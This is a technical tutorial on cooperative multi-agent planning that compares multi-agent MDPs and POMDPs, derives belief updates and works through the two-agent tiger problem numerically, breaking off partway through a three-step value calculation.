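# Multi-agent MDPs and multi-agent POMDPs: what full observability removes from team planning, and how Monte Carlo tree search handles a hidden state

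## Background: planning for a team with one shared goal

Cooperative multi-agent planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a team of decision-makers, or agents, should act over many steps when they all share one goal and none can be sure what an action will do. The agents may be robots, sensors, traffic lights or programs. *A Concise Introduction to Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek and Amato, 2016) describes two robots that clear the trash from an office. Either robot can carry a small can alone, but a large can takes both of them, and their batteries drain at a rate that nobody can predict exactly. Neither robot has a goal of its own, so a plan is judged only by how well the team clears the trash.

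One way to plan for a team with one shared goal is to treat it as a single decision-maker that picks an action for every agent at once. The difficulty of planning depends heavily on whether the team can see the state of the world. In a multi-agent Markov decision process (MMDP), every agent sees the full state at every step. In a multi-agent partially observable Markov decision process (MPOMDP), the state is hidden, and the agents share everything they observe. Both models extend the single-agent Markov decision process, which dates from the 1950s.

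### The Markov decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes one agent acting in discrete steps. It has a set of states $S$ and a set of actions $A$. A transition function $T(s' \mid s,a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a reward function $R(s,a)$ gives the expected reward for taking $a$ in $s$. At each step the agent sees the current state, chooses an action and receives a reward. The process then moves to the next state according to $T$.

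The chapter *Exact Solution Methods* in Kochenderfer, Wheeler and Wray's textbook *Algorithms for Decision Making* (2022) illustrates the model with two aircraft on converging paths. The state is the positions and velocities of both aircraft, and the actions are to climb, descend or stay level. A collision has a large negative reward and each climb or descent has a small one, so the agent has to manoeuvre early enough to avoid the other aircraft but late enough to avoid needless manoeuvres.

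The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Whoever defines the states must therefore include everything that helps predict the next one. For the aircraft, positions alone are not enough, because two aircraft at the same distance may be closing fast or drifting apart. Once the state also includes velocity, earlier states don't improve the prediction.

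Rewards arrive step by step, and a planner needs one number to maximise. If the problem lasts a fixed number of steps $h$, the horizon, that number can simply be the sum of the rewards. If the problem has no fixed end the sum may be infinite, and the usual remedy is a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and less than 1, which shrinks later rewards:

$$r_1+\gamma r_2+\gamma^2 r_3+\dots$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, a reward of 10 received five steps from now counts for about 5.9. With $\gamma=0.5$, it counts for about 0.3, so rewards more than a few steps away have little effect on the agent's choices.

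A policy $\pi$ is a rule that assigns an action to each state. The Markov assumption is what allows so simple a rule, since an agent that knows the present state gains nothing from remembering how it got there. With a finite horizon the best action may also depend on the time left (a basketball player should try a shot from half court only in the last seconds). The value of a state under a policy, $V^\pi(s)$, is the expected total of discounted rewards for an agent that starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. The optimal value $V^*(s)$ is the highest that any policy can reach, and it satisfies the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

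$$V^*(s)=\max_{a\in A}\Big(R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'\in S}T(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*(s')\Big)$$

In words, the value of a state is the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted average value of the states that action may lead to. The expression in brackets is called the action value, $Q^*(s,a)$. An agent that knows $Q^*$ needs no further planning, because it can simply take the action with the highest value in its current state.

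The equation defines $V^*$ in terms of itself, so it can be solved by iteration. Value iteration starts from a guess, commonly zero for every state, puts it into the right-hand side, takes the result as the next guess, and repeats. The guesses converge to $V^*$. If no state's value changed by more than $\delta$ in the last round, the current guess is within $\delta\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ of $V^*$. This bound is $9\delta$ for $\gamma=0.9$ and $99\delta$ for $\gamma=0.99$, so giving distant rewards more weight increases the computing time needed for the same accuracy.

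### From one agent to a team

Now suppose there are $n$ agents, each with its own set of actions $A_i$. A joint action $a=\langle a_1,\dots,a_n\rangle$ is one action for each agent, chosen together. The transition and reward functions now take a joint action instead of a single action, and the team shares the reward $R(s,a)$. The Bellman equation keeps the same form, with the maximum taken over joint actions.

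That maximum is hard to compute for large teams. If each agent has $d$ actions, a team of $n$ agents has $d^n$ joint actions. With three actions each, two agents have 9 joint actions, ten have 59,049, and twenty have about 3.5 billion. Value iteration has to compare all of them in every state and in every round. The number of states often grows with the team too, since ten robots can be arranged in far more ways than one.

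Planning for each agent separately takes much less computation, but it only works in some problems. *Decentralized Control of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, a survey by Amato, Chowdhary and colleagues, explains that if no agent affects another agent's state, observations or reward, the planner can solve a separate small problem for each. With ten agents and three actions each, it then considers 30 actions instead of 59,049 joint actions. The office robots don't meet this condition. The value of "go to the large can" for the left robot depends on whether the right robot is going there too, so the planner has to consider their actions together.

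When all agents share one reward, the best joint policy is well defined, and the difficulty is computing it. If each agent had its own reward, the problem would belong to game theory, and there would generally be no best joint policy, only equilibria, some better for one agent and some better for another.

Oliehoek and Amato assume that the agents do not see the rewards while they act. The planner uses the reward function to define its objective. This assumption matters when the state is hidden, because seeing the rewards might give the agents information about the state that their sensors had missed. For the agents to learn anything from a reward, the model has to include it among their observations.

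### Simulators, and planning offline or online

Using the Bellman equation requires writing down $T$ and $R$. For a problem with $N$ states, the transition table for a single action may have $N^2$ entries, and a team problem needs such a table for each joint action. The input becomes too large to read well before the computation takes too long.

Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, instead use a simulator, also called a generative model. This is a program that takes a state and an action and returns a reward and a next state, drawn at random with the right probabilities. It doesn't have to give the probabilities themselves, so a planner with a simulator has less information than one with full tables. It still has more than an agent that goes through the problem only once, because it can return to any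 state as often as it needs and try a different action. For hidden-state problems, the simulator also returns an observation, as in Silver and Veness's *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs* (2010).

Simulators suit online planning. Value iteration is an offline method, which computes an action for every state before the agent acts, and the agent then looks its actions up. An online planner instead looks some number of steps ahead from the current state, chooses one action, waits for the result, and plans again from there. Often only a tiny fraction of the states are within reach of the current one, and the planner can ignore the rest.

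How far ahead a planner should look depends on the problem. *Online Planning*, another chapter of the textbook by Kochenderfer and his co-authors, returns to the two aircraft and compares three depths. With a depth of 10, the planner advises a climb or descent only in the last 10 seconds before a possible collision, which is too late to be safe. A depth of 20 is better but still misses cases where an earlier warning would help, and increasing the depth beyond 40 brings no further improvement.

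Kearns and colleagues' algorithm plans online, starting from the present state. It runs the simulator $C$ times for each of the $k$ available actions, then does the same from every resulting state, down to a depth $H$. It then works backwards through the tree. At each state, it averages over the $C$ samples for each action and passes the highest average up to the level above. Kearns and colleagues proved that the chosen actions come as close to optimal as the user requires, provided $C$ and $H$ are large enough. They also proved that the time per decision does not depend on the number of states, so the algorithm can handle problems with infinitely many states.

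The time does depend on the number of actions, as $(kC)^H$. For a single agent with three actions, ten samples per action and a depth of three, the tree has 27,000 leaves. Four such agents have $3^4 = 81$ joint actions, so $k$ is 81 and the tree has about 531 million leaves. (The proof requires far larger values of $C$ and $H$.) Planning online with a simulator therefore removes the dependence on the size of the state space, but not the dependence on the number of joint actions, which is the difficulty specific to teams.

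Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), the family of methods behind most of the planners discussed below, grows its tree one simulation at a time and spends more simulations on the actions that look promising. This helps with the tree's depth but not, by itself, with its width, because the planner has to try a joint action before it can tell whether the action is promising. *MALinZero* (Tang and Chen, 2025) and *NonZero* (2026) both start from this problem. With $d^n$ branches at every node, a search that expands them naively uses up its simulations before it has learned much about any of them.

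### What the members of a team may know

So far we have assumed that the agents see the state. If they all do, the model is an MMDP, and one can imagine, with Oliehoek and Amato, a "puppeteer" who looks at the state and moves every agent. If the state is hidden but the agents share all their actions and observations instantly and without error, the model is an MPOMDP. A puppeteer can still control the team, but must act on a belief, which is a probability distribution over states given everything the team has done and observed. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (2026) accordingly describes the solution as a single joint policy from beliefs to joint actions. If the agents cannot communicate freely, each must act on its own observations alone, so there is no puppeteer, and the model is a decentralized POMDP, or Dec-POMDP. *Collaborative Agents*, the textbook's chapter on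 teams, also classifies the models by what the agents can observe and whether communication is free. It includes the case where no agent sees the whole state but their combined observations reveal it, as when each robot knows its own exact position and the state is just the list of positions. With free communication, such a team has an MMDP. In general, though, combining observations does not reveal the state. For example, two robots with poor sensors can share everything they observe and still not know whether a can is full.

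### The two-agent tiger problem

A small example will serve for comparing these cases. Nair, Tambe and colleagues, in *Taming Decentralized POMDPs* (2003), adapted it from a well-known single-agent puzzle, and it has since become a standard benchmark. Two agents stand in a hallway with two doors. Behind one door is a tiger and behind the other a treasure, and at the start each arrangement has probability one half. There are thus two states, tiger left and tiger right. At each step each agent either listens, opens the left door or opens the right door, which makes nine joint actions. The team's reward depends on the joint action and on where the tiger is:

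| What the two agents do | Team reward |
|---|---|
| Both listen | −2 |
| Both open the treasure door | +20 |
| Both open the tiger's door | −50 |
| They open different doors | −100 |
| One listens, the other opens the treasure door | +9 |
| One listens, the other opens the tiger's door | −101 |

Most rewards in the table are the sum of the two agents' contributions. An agent contributes −1 by listening, 10 by opening the treasure door, and −100 by opening the tiger's door alone. The two exceptions are opening different doors, which gives −100 rather than the sum of −90, and opening the tiger's door together, which gives −50 rather than −200. The second exception makes this a team problem because opening a door is much less risky for an agent if its partner opens the same one, so neither agent can value its own action without knowing the other's.

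After each step, every agent hears the tiger behind either the left door or the right. If both agents listened, each hears the correct door with probability 0.85, independently of the other. Both are right with probability 0.72 and both wrong with probability 0.02, and in about a quarter of cases they hear different doors. If either agent opened a door, each hears the tiger behind a random door. An agent that listens while its partner opens a door therefore incurs the penalty for listening and learns nothing.

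Opening either door also resets the problem. The tiger goes behind the left or right door with equal probability, and the agents continue, so over a long run they may collect the treasure many times. An agent that listened while its partner opened a door hears "left" or "right" as usual, so unless its partner tells it that the door was opened, it cannot know that its earlier evidence is now useless.

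The rewards above come from the first of two tables that Nair and colleagues tried, which Oliehoek and Amato also use. The second table is identical except that the agents lose nothing by opening the right-hand door together when the tiger is behind it. Results for the two tables are not comparable.

A simulator for this problem takes only a few lines of code. Given "tiger left" and two agents that listen, it returns "tiger left", a reward of −2 and two sounds, each "left" with probability 0.85. Given any joint action that opens a door, it looks up the reward in the table and independently picks the tiger's new place and each agent's sound, with left and right equally likely. Because the simulator takes a definite state as input, a planner can run it with the tiger on the left and then with the tiger on the right, even while the two agents do not know where the tiger is.

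## The two models: a visible state and a hidden state

Boutilier (1996), in *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes*, introduced the multi-agent MDP (MMDP) to investigate how far single-agent planning and learning methods carry over to a team. An MMDP is a tuple $\langle D,S,A,T,R\rangle$ with a horizon $h$ or a discount factor $\gamma$. Here $D=\{1,\dots,n\}$ is the set of agents, $A=A_1\times\dots\times A_n$ is the set of joint actions, and $S$, $T$ and $R$ are the states, the transition function and the shared reward, as before. Every agent sees the state $s$ before it acts. In game theory terms, an MMDP is a cooperative game for $n$ players who all have the same utility function.

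An MMDP becomes an ordinary MDP if we ignore the fact that an action has $n$ parts. *Multiagent Planning with Factored MDPs* (Guestrin, Koller and Parr, 2001) treats the whole team as one large MDP whose action space is the set of joint actions. Any method that solves MDPs then returns an optimal joint policy $\pi^*$, which assigns a joint action to each state. The team can split this policy into one policy per agent, because the $i$-th part of $\pi^*(s)$ is agent $i$'s action in state $s$. The agents don't need to communicate while they act, because they all see the same state and each performs its own part of the same joint action.

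### When several joint actions are equally good

This works if all the agents carry out parts of the same joint policy. If each agent computes a policy for itself, they will all arrive at the same optimal values, because the Bellman equation has only one solution. But two joint actions may have the same value, and the equation does not determine which to take.

In *Exploiting Sparse Interactions for Optimizing Communication in Dec-MDPs*, Melo, Spaan and Witwicki describe two robots that start on opposite sides of a narrow doorway, each with a goal on the far side. A collision in the doorway carries a large penalty for the team, so if both robots arrive together, one has to wait. If it makes no difference which one waits, ⟨go, wait⟩ and ⟨wait, go⟩ are both optimal. But if the first robot settles on ⟨go, wait⟩ and the second on ⟨wait, go⟩, both go and they collide, even though each has correctly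 followed an optimal joint policy. If each robot instead tosses a fair coin to choose its action, they collide a quarter of the time, both wait a quarter of the time, and one goes while the other waits only half of the time.

This is the coordination problem, and it exists even though both robots see the whole state and have a perfect model. Boutilier discusses two remedies. The designer can impose a convention, such as "the robot with the lower number goes first", or the agents can learn one from repeated attempts. A general convention is to give every agent the same ordered list of all joint actions and have them take the first one that has the highest value. Boutilier emphasizes solving the problem locally, at individual states, so that the doorway robots need to agree only about the doorway and not the rest of the building.

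Without a convention, the optimal values themselves can mislead the team. Suppose that getting through the doorway in turn is worth 10, that a failed attempt costs nothing except one step, and that $\gamma=0.9$. The Bellman equation gives the doorway a value of 10. For robots that toss coins until they succeed, the value $V$ satisfies

$$V=0.5\cdot 10+0.5\cdot 0.9\,V,$$

which gives about 9.1. If there is also a longer route worth 9.5 that needs no coordination, the Bellman equation recommends the doorway, and these robots would do better on the longer route. Boutilier, in *Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems*, therefore extends value iteration by adding the state of the coordination mechanism to the state of the world. For the robots, this could be a record of whether they have already settled who goes first. The doorway is then worth 10 once they have settled it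 and less before.

For the planners in the rest of this report, the simplest solution is to compute the joint action centrally and send each agent its part. If agents plan separately by random simulation, a tie-breaking rule is not enough, because their estimates differ by chance and they may rank the joint actions differently even when only one is best. They can avoid these differences by running the same program with the same random numbers.

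### The multi-agent POMDP

In a multi-agent POMDP the agents do not see $s$. The definition by Galesloot, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Factored Online Planning in Many-Agent POMDPs*, keeps all the components of the MMDP and adds the following:

- a set of joint observations $\Omega=\Omega_1\times\dots\times\Omega_n$, where a joint observation $o=\langle o_1,\dots,o_n\rangle$ is the tuple of what all the agents observe at one step;
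- an observation function $O(o\mid a,s')$, the probability of the joint observation $o$ when the joint action $a$ has led to the state $s'$;
- an initial belief $b_0$, a probability distribution over the states in which the problem may start.

In the tiger problem each agent hears "left" or "right", so there are four joint observations. Their number grows exponentially with the size of the team, as the number of joint actions does, and ten such agents would have 1,024. The two agents mishear independently, so the probability of a joint observation is the product of two individual probabilities, but the model doesn't require this independence. Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, use a joint observation function and note that it separates into individual ones only in some cases. If a passing lorry made both agents mishear at once, for example,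 the model would need a probability for each joint observation.

In each step of an MPOMDP, the team takes a joint action, the state changes, and each agent $i$ receives its own part $o_i$ of the joint observation $o$. Each agent then broadcasts its part to all the others, so they all know $o$ before the next joint action. The broadcast has to be instant, or the agents would choose their next actions before the messages arrive. Sending a message must not reduce the team's reward, or the team would have to weigh the value of each message against that loss. The channel also has to be noiseless, because noise could leave two agents with different versions of $o$. Pynadath and Tambe also assume that all the agents know that the channel works this way, and know that the others know it, so a sender can rely on its message having arrived.

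The tuple does not specify this broadcast. Oliehoek and Amato point out that the same tuple also defines a Dec-POMDP, in which each agent must act on its own history alone, so they add a description of the agents to the definition. In an MPOMDP, each agent computes a belief from its own observations and those of the other agents, which it does not receive in a Dec-POMDP. A file that lists only the states, actions, observations, probabilities and rewards is therefore not enough to tell which model a planner has solved.

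Pynadath and Tambe prove that a team with a free communication channel cannot gain by withholding observations. A team that shares every observation can do at least as well as one in which some agents stay silent, send summaries or even lie. Each agent in the sharing team has everyone's observations, so it can work out which messages the other team's agents would have sent and how each would have responded. The sharing team can therefore copy the other team's behaviour exactly and collect the same expected reward, and it may do better. The argument depends on messages being free, since the sharing team may send many more of them. Goldman and Zilberstein (2004), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, likewise find that when agents can communicate directly, exchanging their local observations is enough for optimal control, so they need no richer language for plans or intentions.

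Pynadath and Tambe then use this result to reduce the team to a single-agent POMDP with the same states, transition probabilities and rewards. Its actions are the team's joint actions, and its observations are the team's joint observations. A policy for this single agent assigns an action to each sequence of observations. The team can follow the same policy and earn the same expected reward, because every member has the same sequence after the broadcast. The single agent can likewise follow any team policy, so an optimal policy for the single agent is optimal for the team. Any planner for single-agent POMDPs can therefore run on an MPOMDP without changes, although the number of joint actions and joint observations may make it too slow to be practical. As before, agents that plan separately need a common rule for breaking ties in order to coordinate.

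### From the joint history to a belief

What should the team base its decisions on, if it does not see the state? Everything it has to go on is the initial belief and the joint history, which is the sequence of joint actions and joint observations so far:

$$h_t=(a_0,o_1,a_1,o_2,\dots,a_{t-1},o_t)$$

The agents don't have to report their actions if they all follow the same deterministic joint policy, because each can work out the others' actions from the shared observations. A policy could assign a joint action to each joint history, but there are far too many histories. With nine joint actions and four joint observations, the tiger problem has 36 possible histories after one step and about 60 million after five.

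The team can replace the history by its belief $b$, which gives each state $s$ a probability $b(s)$. After each step the team computes a new belief $b'$ from the old belief $b$, the joint action $a$ and the joint observation $o$. Kaelbling et al. (1998) derive the formula for a single agent, and because of the reduction above it holds for a team without any change. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of a state $s'$ is

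$$b'(s')=\Pr(s'\mid b,a,o)=\frac{\Pr(o\mid s',a,b)\,\Pr(s'\mid b,a)}{\Pr(o\mid b,a)}$$

The first factor in the numerator is just the observation function. Given the state the team has reached and the action that led there, what the agents observe does not depend on what they believed before. The second factor is the probability of reaching $s'$ from a state that the team doesn't know exactly, so it is an average over the possible previous states. Putting these in gives

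$$b'(s')=\frac{O(o\mid a,s')\sum_{s\in S}T(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)}{\Pr(o\mid b,a)}$$

The denominator is the same for every $s'$, so in practice one computes the numerator for each state and divides it by the sum of all the numerators, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

The sum in the numerator predicts where the team may be after the action, and the factor $O$ corrects this prediction using what the agents observed. Kaelbling et al. illustrate both with a corridor of four squares, where the third square is the goal. The agent can recognise the goal when it stands on it, but the other three squares look alike. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and an agent that runs into a wall stays where it is. At first the agent is equally likely to be on any of the three ordinary squares. It moves east and doesn't see the goal. The prediction puts it on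 the four squares with probabilities 0.067, 0.3, 0.333 and 0.3. Since it is not on the goal, the third number drops to zero, and dividing the others by their sum gives 0.1, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. If it moves east again and still doesn't see the goal, the probability of the last square rises to 0.736.

### The tiger problem worked through

In the tiger problem, the belief is a single number $b$, the probability that the tiger is on the left. Suppose $b=0.5$ and both agents listen. Listening does not move the tiger, so the prediction step leaves the belief at 0.5, and only the correction step can change it.

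If both agents hear the tiger on the left, the probability of these two reports is $0.85\times0.85=0.7225$ when the tiger is on the left and $0.15\times0.15=0.0225$ when it is on the right. The new belief is

$$b'=\frac{0.5\times0.7225}{0.5\times0.7225+0.5\times0.0225}\approx 0.9698$$

If one agent hears "left" and the other "right", the probability of the two reports is $0.85\times0.15=0.1275$ wherever the tiger is. The two halves of the denominator are then equal, and the belief stays at exactly 0.5. The denominators also give the probability of each outcome before the agents listen:

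| What the two agents hear | Probability | New belief that the tiger is on the left |
|---|---|---|
| Both hear "left" | 0.3725 | 0.9698 |
| They hear different sides | 0.255 | 0.5 |
| Both hear "right" | 0.3725 | 0.0302 |

After two different reports, the team knows no more than it did at the start. If the agents could not share their reports, the one that heard "left" would put the probability at 0.85 and the one that heard "right" would put it at 0.15. The broadcast gives both agents the same belief, which in this case is less confident than either agent's would be alone.

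The figure of 0.9698 depends on the agents mishearing independently. If they always misheard together, the second report would add nothing to the first, so two agreeing reports would give only 0.85. A planner that assumed independence would then be far too confident.

When either agent opens a door, the prediction alone determines the new belief. The reset brings the belief back to 0.5 whatever it was before, and the sounds that follow are random, so they don't change it.

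### Why the belief can replace the history

The belief is a sufficient statistic for the joint history, so given the belief, no further detail of the past would help the team predict the state or earn more reward. This follows from the Markov assumption. The next state and the reward depend on the present state and the joint action, and the next joint observation depends on the next state and the joint action. The past therefore affects the future only through the present state, and the belief already contains all that the past reveals about that state. Since the update uses only $b$, $a$ and $o$, the team can also discard the history as it goes.

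While the agents only listen, the tiger problem shows how much this saves. Each report of "left" multiplies the odds that the tiger is on the left by $0.85/0.15$, or about 5.7, and each report of "right" divides them by the same number. The belief therefore depends only on how many more reports of "left" than of "right" the team has received, not on their order or which agent heard them. After five steps of listening, there are 1,024 possible sequences of joint observations but only 11 possible beliefs. Two reports of "left" followed by two of "right" return the belief to 0.5, and the team should then act as it would at the start if it has the same number of steps left.

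A best guess at the state would be shorter still, but it is not sufficient. Suppose the tiger started behind the left door with probability 0.6. A team that treated the most probable state as certain would open the right door together at once, for an expected reward of $0.6\times20-0.4\times50=-8$, whereas listening gives a reward of $-2$. Oliehoek and Amato draw the same contrast between POMDPs and much of classical control theory, where one component estimates quantities such as the angles of a robot arm and another treats the estimates as exact, so the controller has no reason to act to gain information.

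The belief is sufficient only for a team that pools its observations. In a Dec-POMDP, an agent could compute a distribution over states from its own observations, but that would not be enough to predict the other agents' actions.

### A decision process whose states are beliefs

Since the belief is all the team needs, and every agent can compute it, one can treat the belief itself as a state that everyone sees. Kaelbling et al. call the result a belief MDP. Its actions are those of the original problem, here the joint actions. The reward for taking $a$ at the belief $b$ is the average over the states,

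$$\rho(b,a)=\sum_{s\in S}b(s)\,R(s,a),$$

and the next belief is random because the next joint observation is random. If $b^{a,o}$ stands for the updated belief after $a$ and $o$, the Bellman equation becomes

$$V^*(b)=\max_{a\in A}\Big(\rho(b,a)+\gamma\sum_{o\in\Omega}\Pr(o\mid b,a)\,V^*(b^{a,o})\Big)$$

This equation has the same form as the one for an MMDP, but it sums over joint observations instead of next states. An optimal policy for the belief MDP is also optimal for the original problem, provided the belief is updated correctly.

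The equation also explains when it pays to gather information. Take the tiger problem with an even belief, two steps left and no discounting. If both agents open the same door, their expected reward is $0.5\times20-0.5\times50=-15$, and every other joint action that opens a door is worse. If they listen first, they pay 2. With probability 0.745 they then hear the same side, and at a belief of 0.9698 opening the other door together is worth about 17.9. With probability 0.255 they hear different sides, and the best they can do in their last step is to listen again, at a cost of 2. Listening first is therefore worth

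$$-2+0.745\times17.9-0.255\times2\approx10.8$$

Listening is valuable because it leads to beliefs at which the team can choose better, even though the problem includes no reward for information itself.

The reward $\rho$ depends on what the team believes, but Kaelbling et al. explain that the agents can't earn more by being optimistic. The belief comes from a correct model by Bayes' rule, so $b(s)$ is the true probability of being in $s$, and $\rho$ is the true expected reward. This no longer holds if the model is incorrect. Suppose the agents hear the correct door with probability 0.75, but their model uses 0.85. After two agreeing reports, the team would compute a belief of 0.9698 and expect 17.9 from opening the door. The correct belief would be only 0.9, and the team would get 13 on average.

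A belief MDP has the form of an ordinary MDP but is much harder to solve. Even with two states, the belief can be any number between 0 and 1, and with $N$ states it consists of $N$ probabilities that add up to 1. The table that value iteration fills in for an MMDP would therefore need infinitely many rows. A single exact belief update can also require $N^2$ terms, because the numerator for each of the $N$ next states is a sum over $N$ previous states. With a million states, that is up to a trillion terms, so planners for large problems approximate the belief with a set of sampled states.

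### When the pooled observations reveal the state

An MMDP requires every agent to see the state, but a weaker condition is enough if the agents can share their observations freely. Melo and his co-authors define both conditions. A problem has full observability if each agent's own observation $o_i$ is compatible with only one state. It has joint full observability if the joint observation $o$ is compatible with only one state, even though the agents' separate observations may each be compatible with many.

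Goldman and Zilberstein give an example of the weaker condition. Two robots move on a grid and try to meet as soon as possible. Each observes its own coordinates exactly but cannot see the other, and a move sometimes fails and leaves the robot where it was. The state is the pair of positions. A 10 by 10 grid has 10,000 states, and a robot that observes only its own square can narrow them to 100. Once the robots have exchanged their coordinates, both know the exact state.

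The belief update gives the same result for any problem with joint full observability. After any joint observation, the factor $O(o\mid a,s')$ is zero for all states but one, so the new belief gives that state probability 1, whatever the belief was before. Of the infinitely many possible beliefs, the team therefore only ever holds the $N$ that give one state probability 1. For these beliefs, $\rho(b,a)$ equals $R(s,a)$, and $T$ gives the probabilities of moving from one to another. The belief MDP is therefore an ordinary MDP over states and joint actions, which is an MMDP. Pynadath and Tambe prove the corresponding reduction for agents that also observe and communicate once before their first action. If the agents must act before observing anything, they may be uncertain about the state for that one step. The robots on the grid still cannot be sure where a move will take them, but they know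 where they are by the time they choose the next one.

A test problem for team planners that has joint full observability and free sharing is an MMDP, even if it is defined with observations and an observation function. A small change to the state can make it an MPOMDP. For example, Goldman and Zilberstein mention that the state might also include the terrain, which may affect where the robots' moves take them and which the robots may have no equipment to sense. The coordinates they exchange then no longer determine the state, so the team needs a belief again, and the robots have to infer the terrain from failed moves.

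## What full observability removes from planning, and what it leaves

If the robots on the grid had a sensor that identified the terrain without error, their problem would be an MMDP again. This would remove much of the planner's work, but most of what makes planning for a team difficult would remain.

### What disappears

Most obviously, full observability removes the belief. A team that sees the state doesn't need to store a distribution over states, update it after every step or approximate it with samples. The planner also doesn't need the observation function $O$, so a mistake in $O$, such as an overestimate of how well the agents hear, doesn't affect the plan.

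Full observability also removes the need to plan over observation histories. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis, 2011) compares the form a policy takes in each model. When the state is visible, a policy is a table of states and time steps, which has 16 entries for eight steps of the tiger problem. A team that pools its observations could use a table of joint observation histories with 21,845 entries, but it needs only 64 if it looks up its action by belief. When the agents can't share observations, each needs an entry for every sequence of sounds it might hear. That is only 255 entries per agent, but an agent can't fill in its table without knowing its partner's, and there are more than $10^{121}$ ways to fill in each one.

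The effect on branching is less simple. After each joint action, a planner for an MPOMDP branches on joint observations. In an MMDP it branches on next states instead, and there may be more of them. If an action can lead to a thousand states and the team's only sensor reports yes or no, a belief has two successors for that action and a state has a thousand. The planner saves work because states recur. However many paths lead to a state, the planner computes its value once for each number of steps left. Beliefs reached by different histories usually differ, so each needs its own computation. (The tiger problem is an exception, because the order of the reports doesn't matter.)

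Agents that see the state also have no reason to act just to gain information, or to tell each other what they observe. *Decentralized Planning under Uncertainty for Teams of Communicating Agents* (Spaan, Gordon and Vlassis, 2006) gives an example in which two agents have to meet in one of two places, called heaven and hell. Meeting in heaven earns a reward, and meeting in hell brings a penalty of the same size. Neither agent knows at the start which place is which, but an agent can find out by visiting a priest, for a small penalty. If the agents can see where heaven is, neither visits the priest. If they can't see it but pool their observations, one visit is enough, because the other agent learns the answer at once. If they can't communicate either, both may have to visit.

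### What stays

The number of joint actions is the same whether or not the team sees the state. Actions still have random outcomes, and a choice made now may matter many steps later. The agents still need a rule for choosing between equally good joint actions.

All four difficulties appear in a benchmark that Oliehoek and his co-authors introduced, in which the agents are firefighters protecting a row of houses. At each step every agent goes to one house, and the team loses reward in proportion to how badly each house is burning. Two agents at the same house put its fire out completely. One agent alone lowers the fire by one level, with probability 0.6 if a neighbouring house is burning and with certainty if not. A burning house with no agent gets worse with probability 0.8 if a neighbouring house is burning and 0.4 if not.

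In the original problem, an agent observes only whether there are flames at its own house, and the observation is unreliable. It sees flames with probability 0.2 when there is no fire and with probability 0.8 when the fire is strong. If every agent could see every fire level, there would be no false alarms, but the team would still have to decide whether to put out one fire together or hold back two separately. That choice depends on how the fire may spread over the next several steps. If the best plan is to send one agent to each of two houses, the agents also have to agree on who goes where. With ten firefighters and four houses, there would be about a million joint actions to compare at each step.

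### Why a better-informed team can do at least as well

Take one set of states, joint actions, probabilities and rewards, and one initial belief $b_0$. Let $V_{\text{MMDP}}$ be the highest expected total reward for a team that sees the state, $V_{\text{MPOMDP}}$ the highest for a team that pools its observations, and $V_{\text{Dec}}$ the highest for a team whose agents each act on their own history. The first of these is an average over starting states, $\sum_s b_0(s)V^*(s)$. Then

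$$V_{\text{MMDP}}\;\ge\;V_{\text{MPOMDP}}\;\ge\;V_{\text{Dec}}$$

The inequalities hold because a better-informed team can imitate a worse-informed one. Pynadath and Tambe's argument for sharing every observation already covers the second inequality, since a team that knows every agent's history can do whatever the separate agents would have done.

For the first inequality, let $\pi$ be any policy for a team that pools its observations. A team in the MMDP sees states instead of observations, but it can follow $\pi$ by simulating observations. After each joint action $a$, it sees the new state $s'$ and draws a joint observation with the probabilities $O(o\mid a,s')$, using a random number generator that all the agents share. It then takes the joint action that $\pi$ prescribes for the history of joint actions and simulated observations. States, actions and observations occur with the same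 probabilities as in the MPOMDP, so the expected reward is the same.

This imitation uses chance and memory, whereas an MMDP policy is just a table of states and time steps. We therefore also have to check that chance and memory can't beat the best table. With one step left, no rule can earn more than $\max_a R(s,a)$ in state $s$. Suppose no rule can earn more than the optimal value $V^*_k$ with $k$ steps left. With $k+1$ steps left, a rule can then do no better than the best joint action followed by $V^*_k$, and by the Bellman equation that is $V^*_{k+1}$. The claim follows for every horizon. (For a discounted problem with no fixed end, choose a horizon so long that the rewards beyond it are negligible.)

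Oliehoek and his co-authors refine the ordering by adding a team whose agents learn each other's observations one step late. They prove that this team's value lies between those of the MPOMDP and the Dec-POMDP. More generally, another step of delay never raises the optimal value.

These inequalities compare optimal policies, which a real planner may not find. A planner that runs out of time on a large MPOMDP can easily produce a worse policy than one that treats the agents separately. A high MMDP value also doesn't give the team a policy it can use, since an agent that doesn't know the state can't look up its action by state.

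The MMDP value is still useful as an upper bound because it takes comparatively little computation. Search algorithms for Dec-POMDPs use such bounds to discard partial plans that can't beat the best plan found so far, and they discard few plans when the bound is loose. Oliehoek and colleagues compared bounds on four steps of the tiger problem. The search took five days with MMDP values, 99 minutes with MPOMDP values, and 53 minutes with the values for one-step delay.

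### The tiger problem with three kinds of information

If both agents can see where the tiger is, they open the treasure door together at every step. They earn 20 each time, so the value for eight steps is 160. This version needs hardly any planning because the best joint action in each state is obvious and no choice affects what the team can earn later.

Let $W_k$ be the optimal value for a team that pools its observations and has $k$ steps left and a uniform belief. With one step left, listening gives a reward of $-2$, and every joint action that opens a door has an expected reward of at most $-15$, so $W_1=-2$.

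With two steps left, the agents listen first and open a door only if their reports agree. This gives $W_2=10.815$, the value rounded to 10.8 above.

With three steps left they again start by listening. If they hear different sides, which has probability 0.255, they are back at an even belief with two steps left, which is worth 10.815. If they hear the same side, the belief in that side is 0.9698, and there are two plans to compare. They can open the other door at once, which is worth 17.886 on average, and then spend the last step listening at a cost of 2, for a total of 15.886. Or they can listen a second time and open a door in the last step. A team that always opens at once after agreeing reports would get

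$$-2+0.745\times15.886+0.255\times10.815\approx12.59$$

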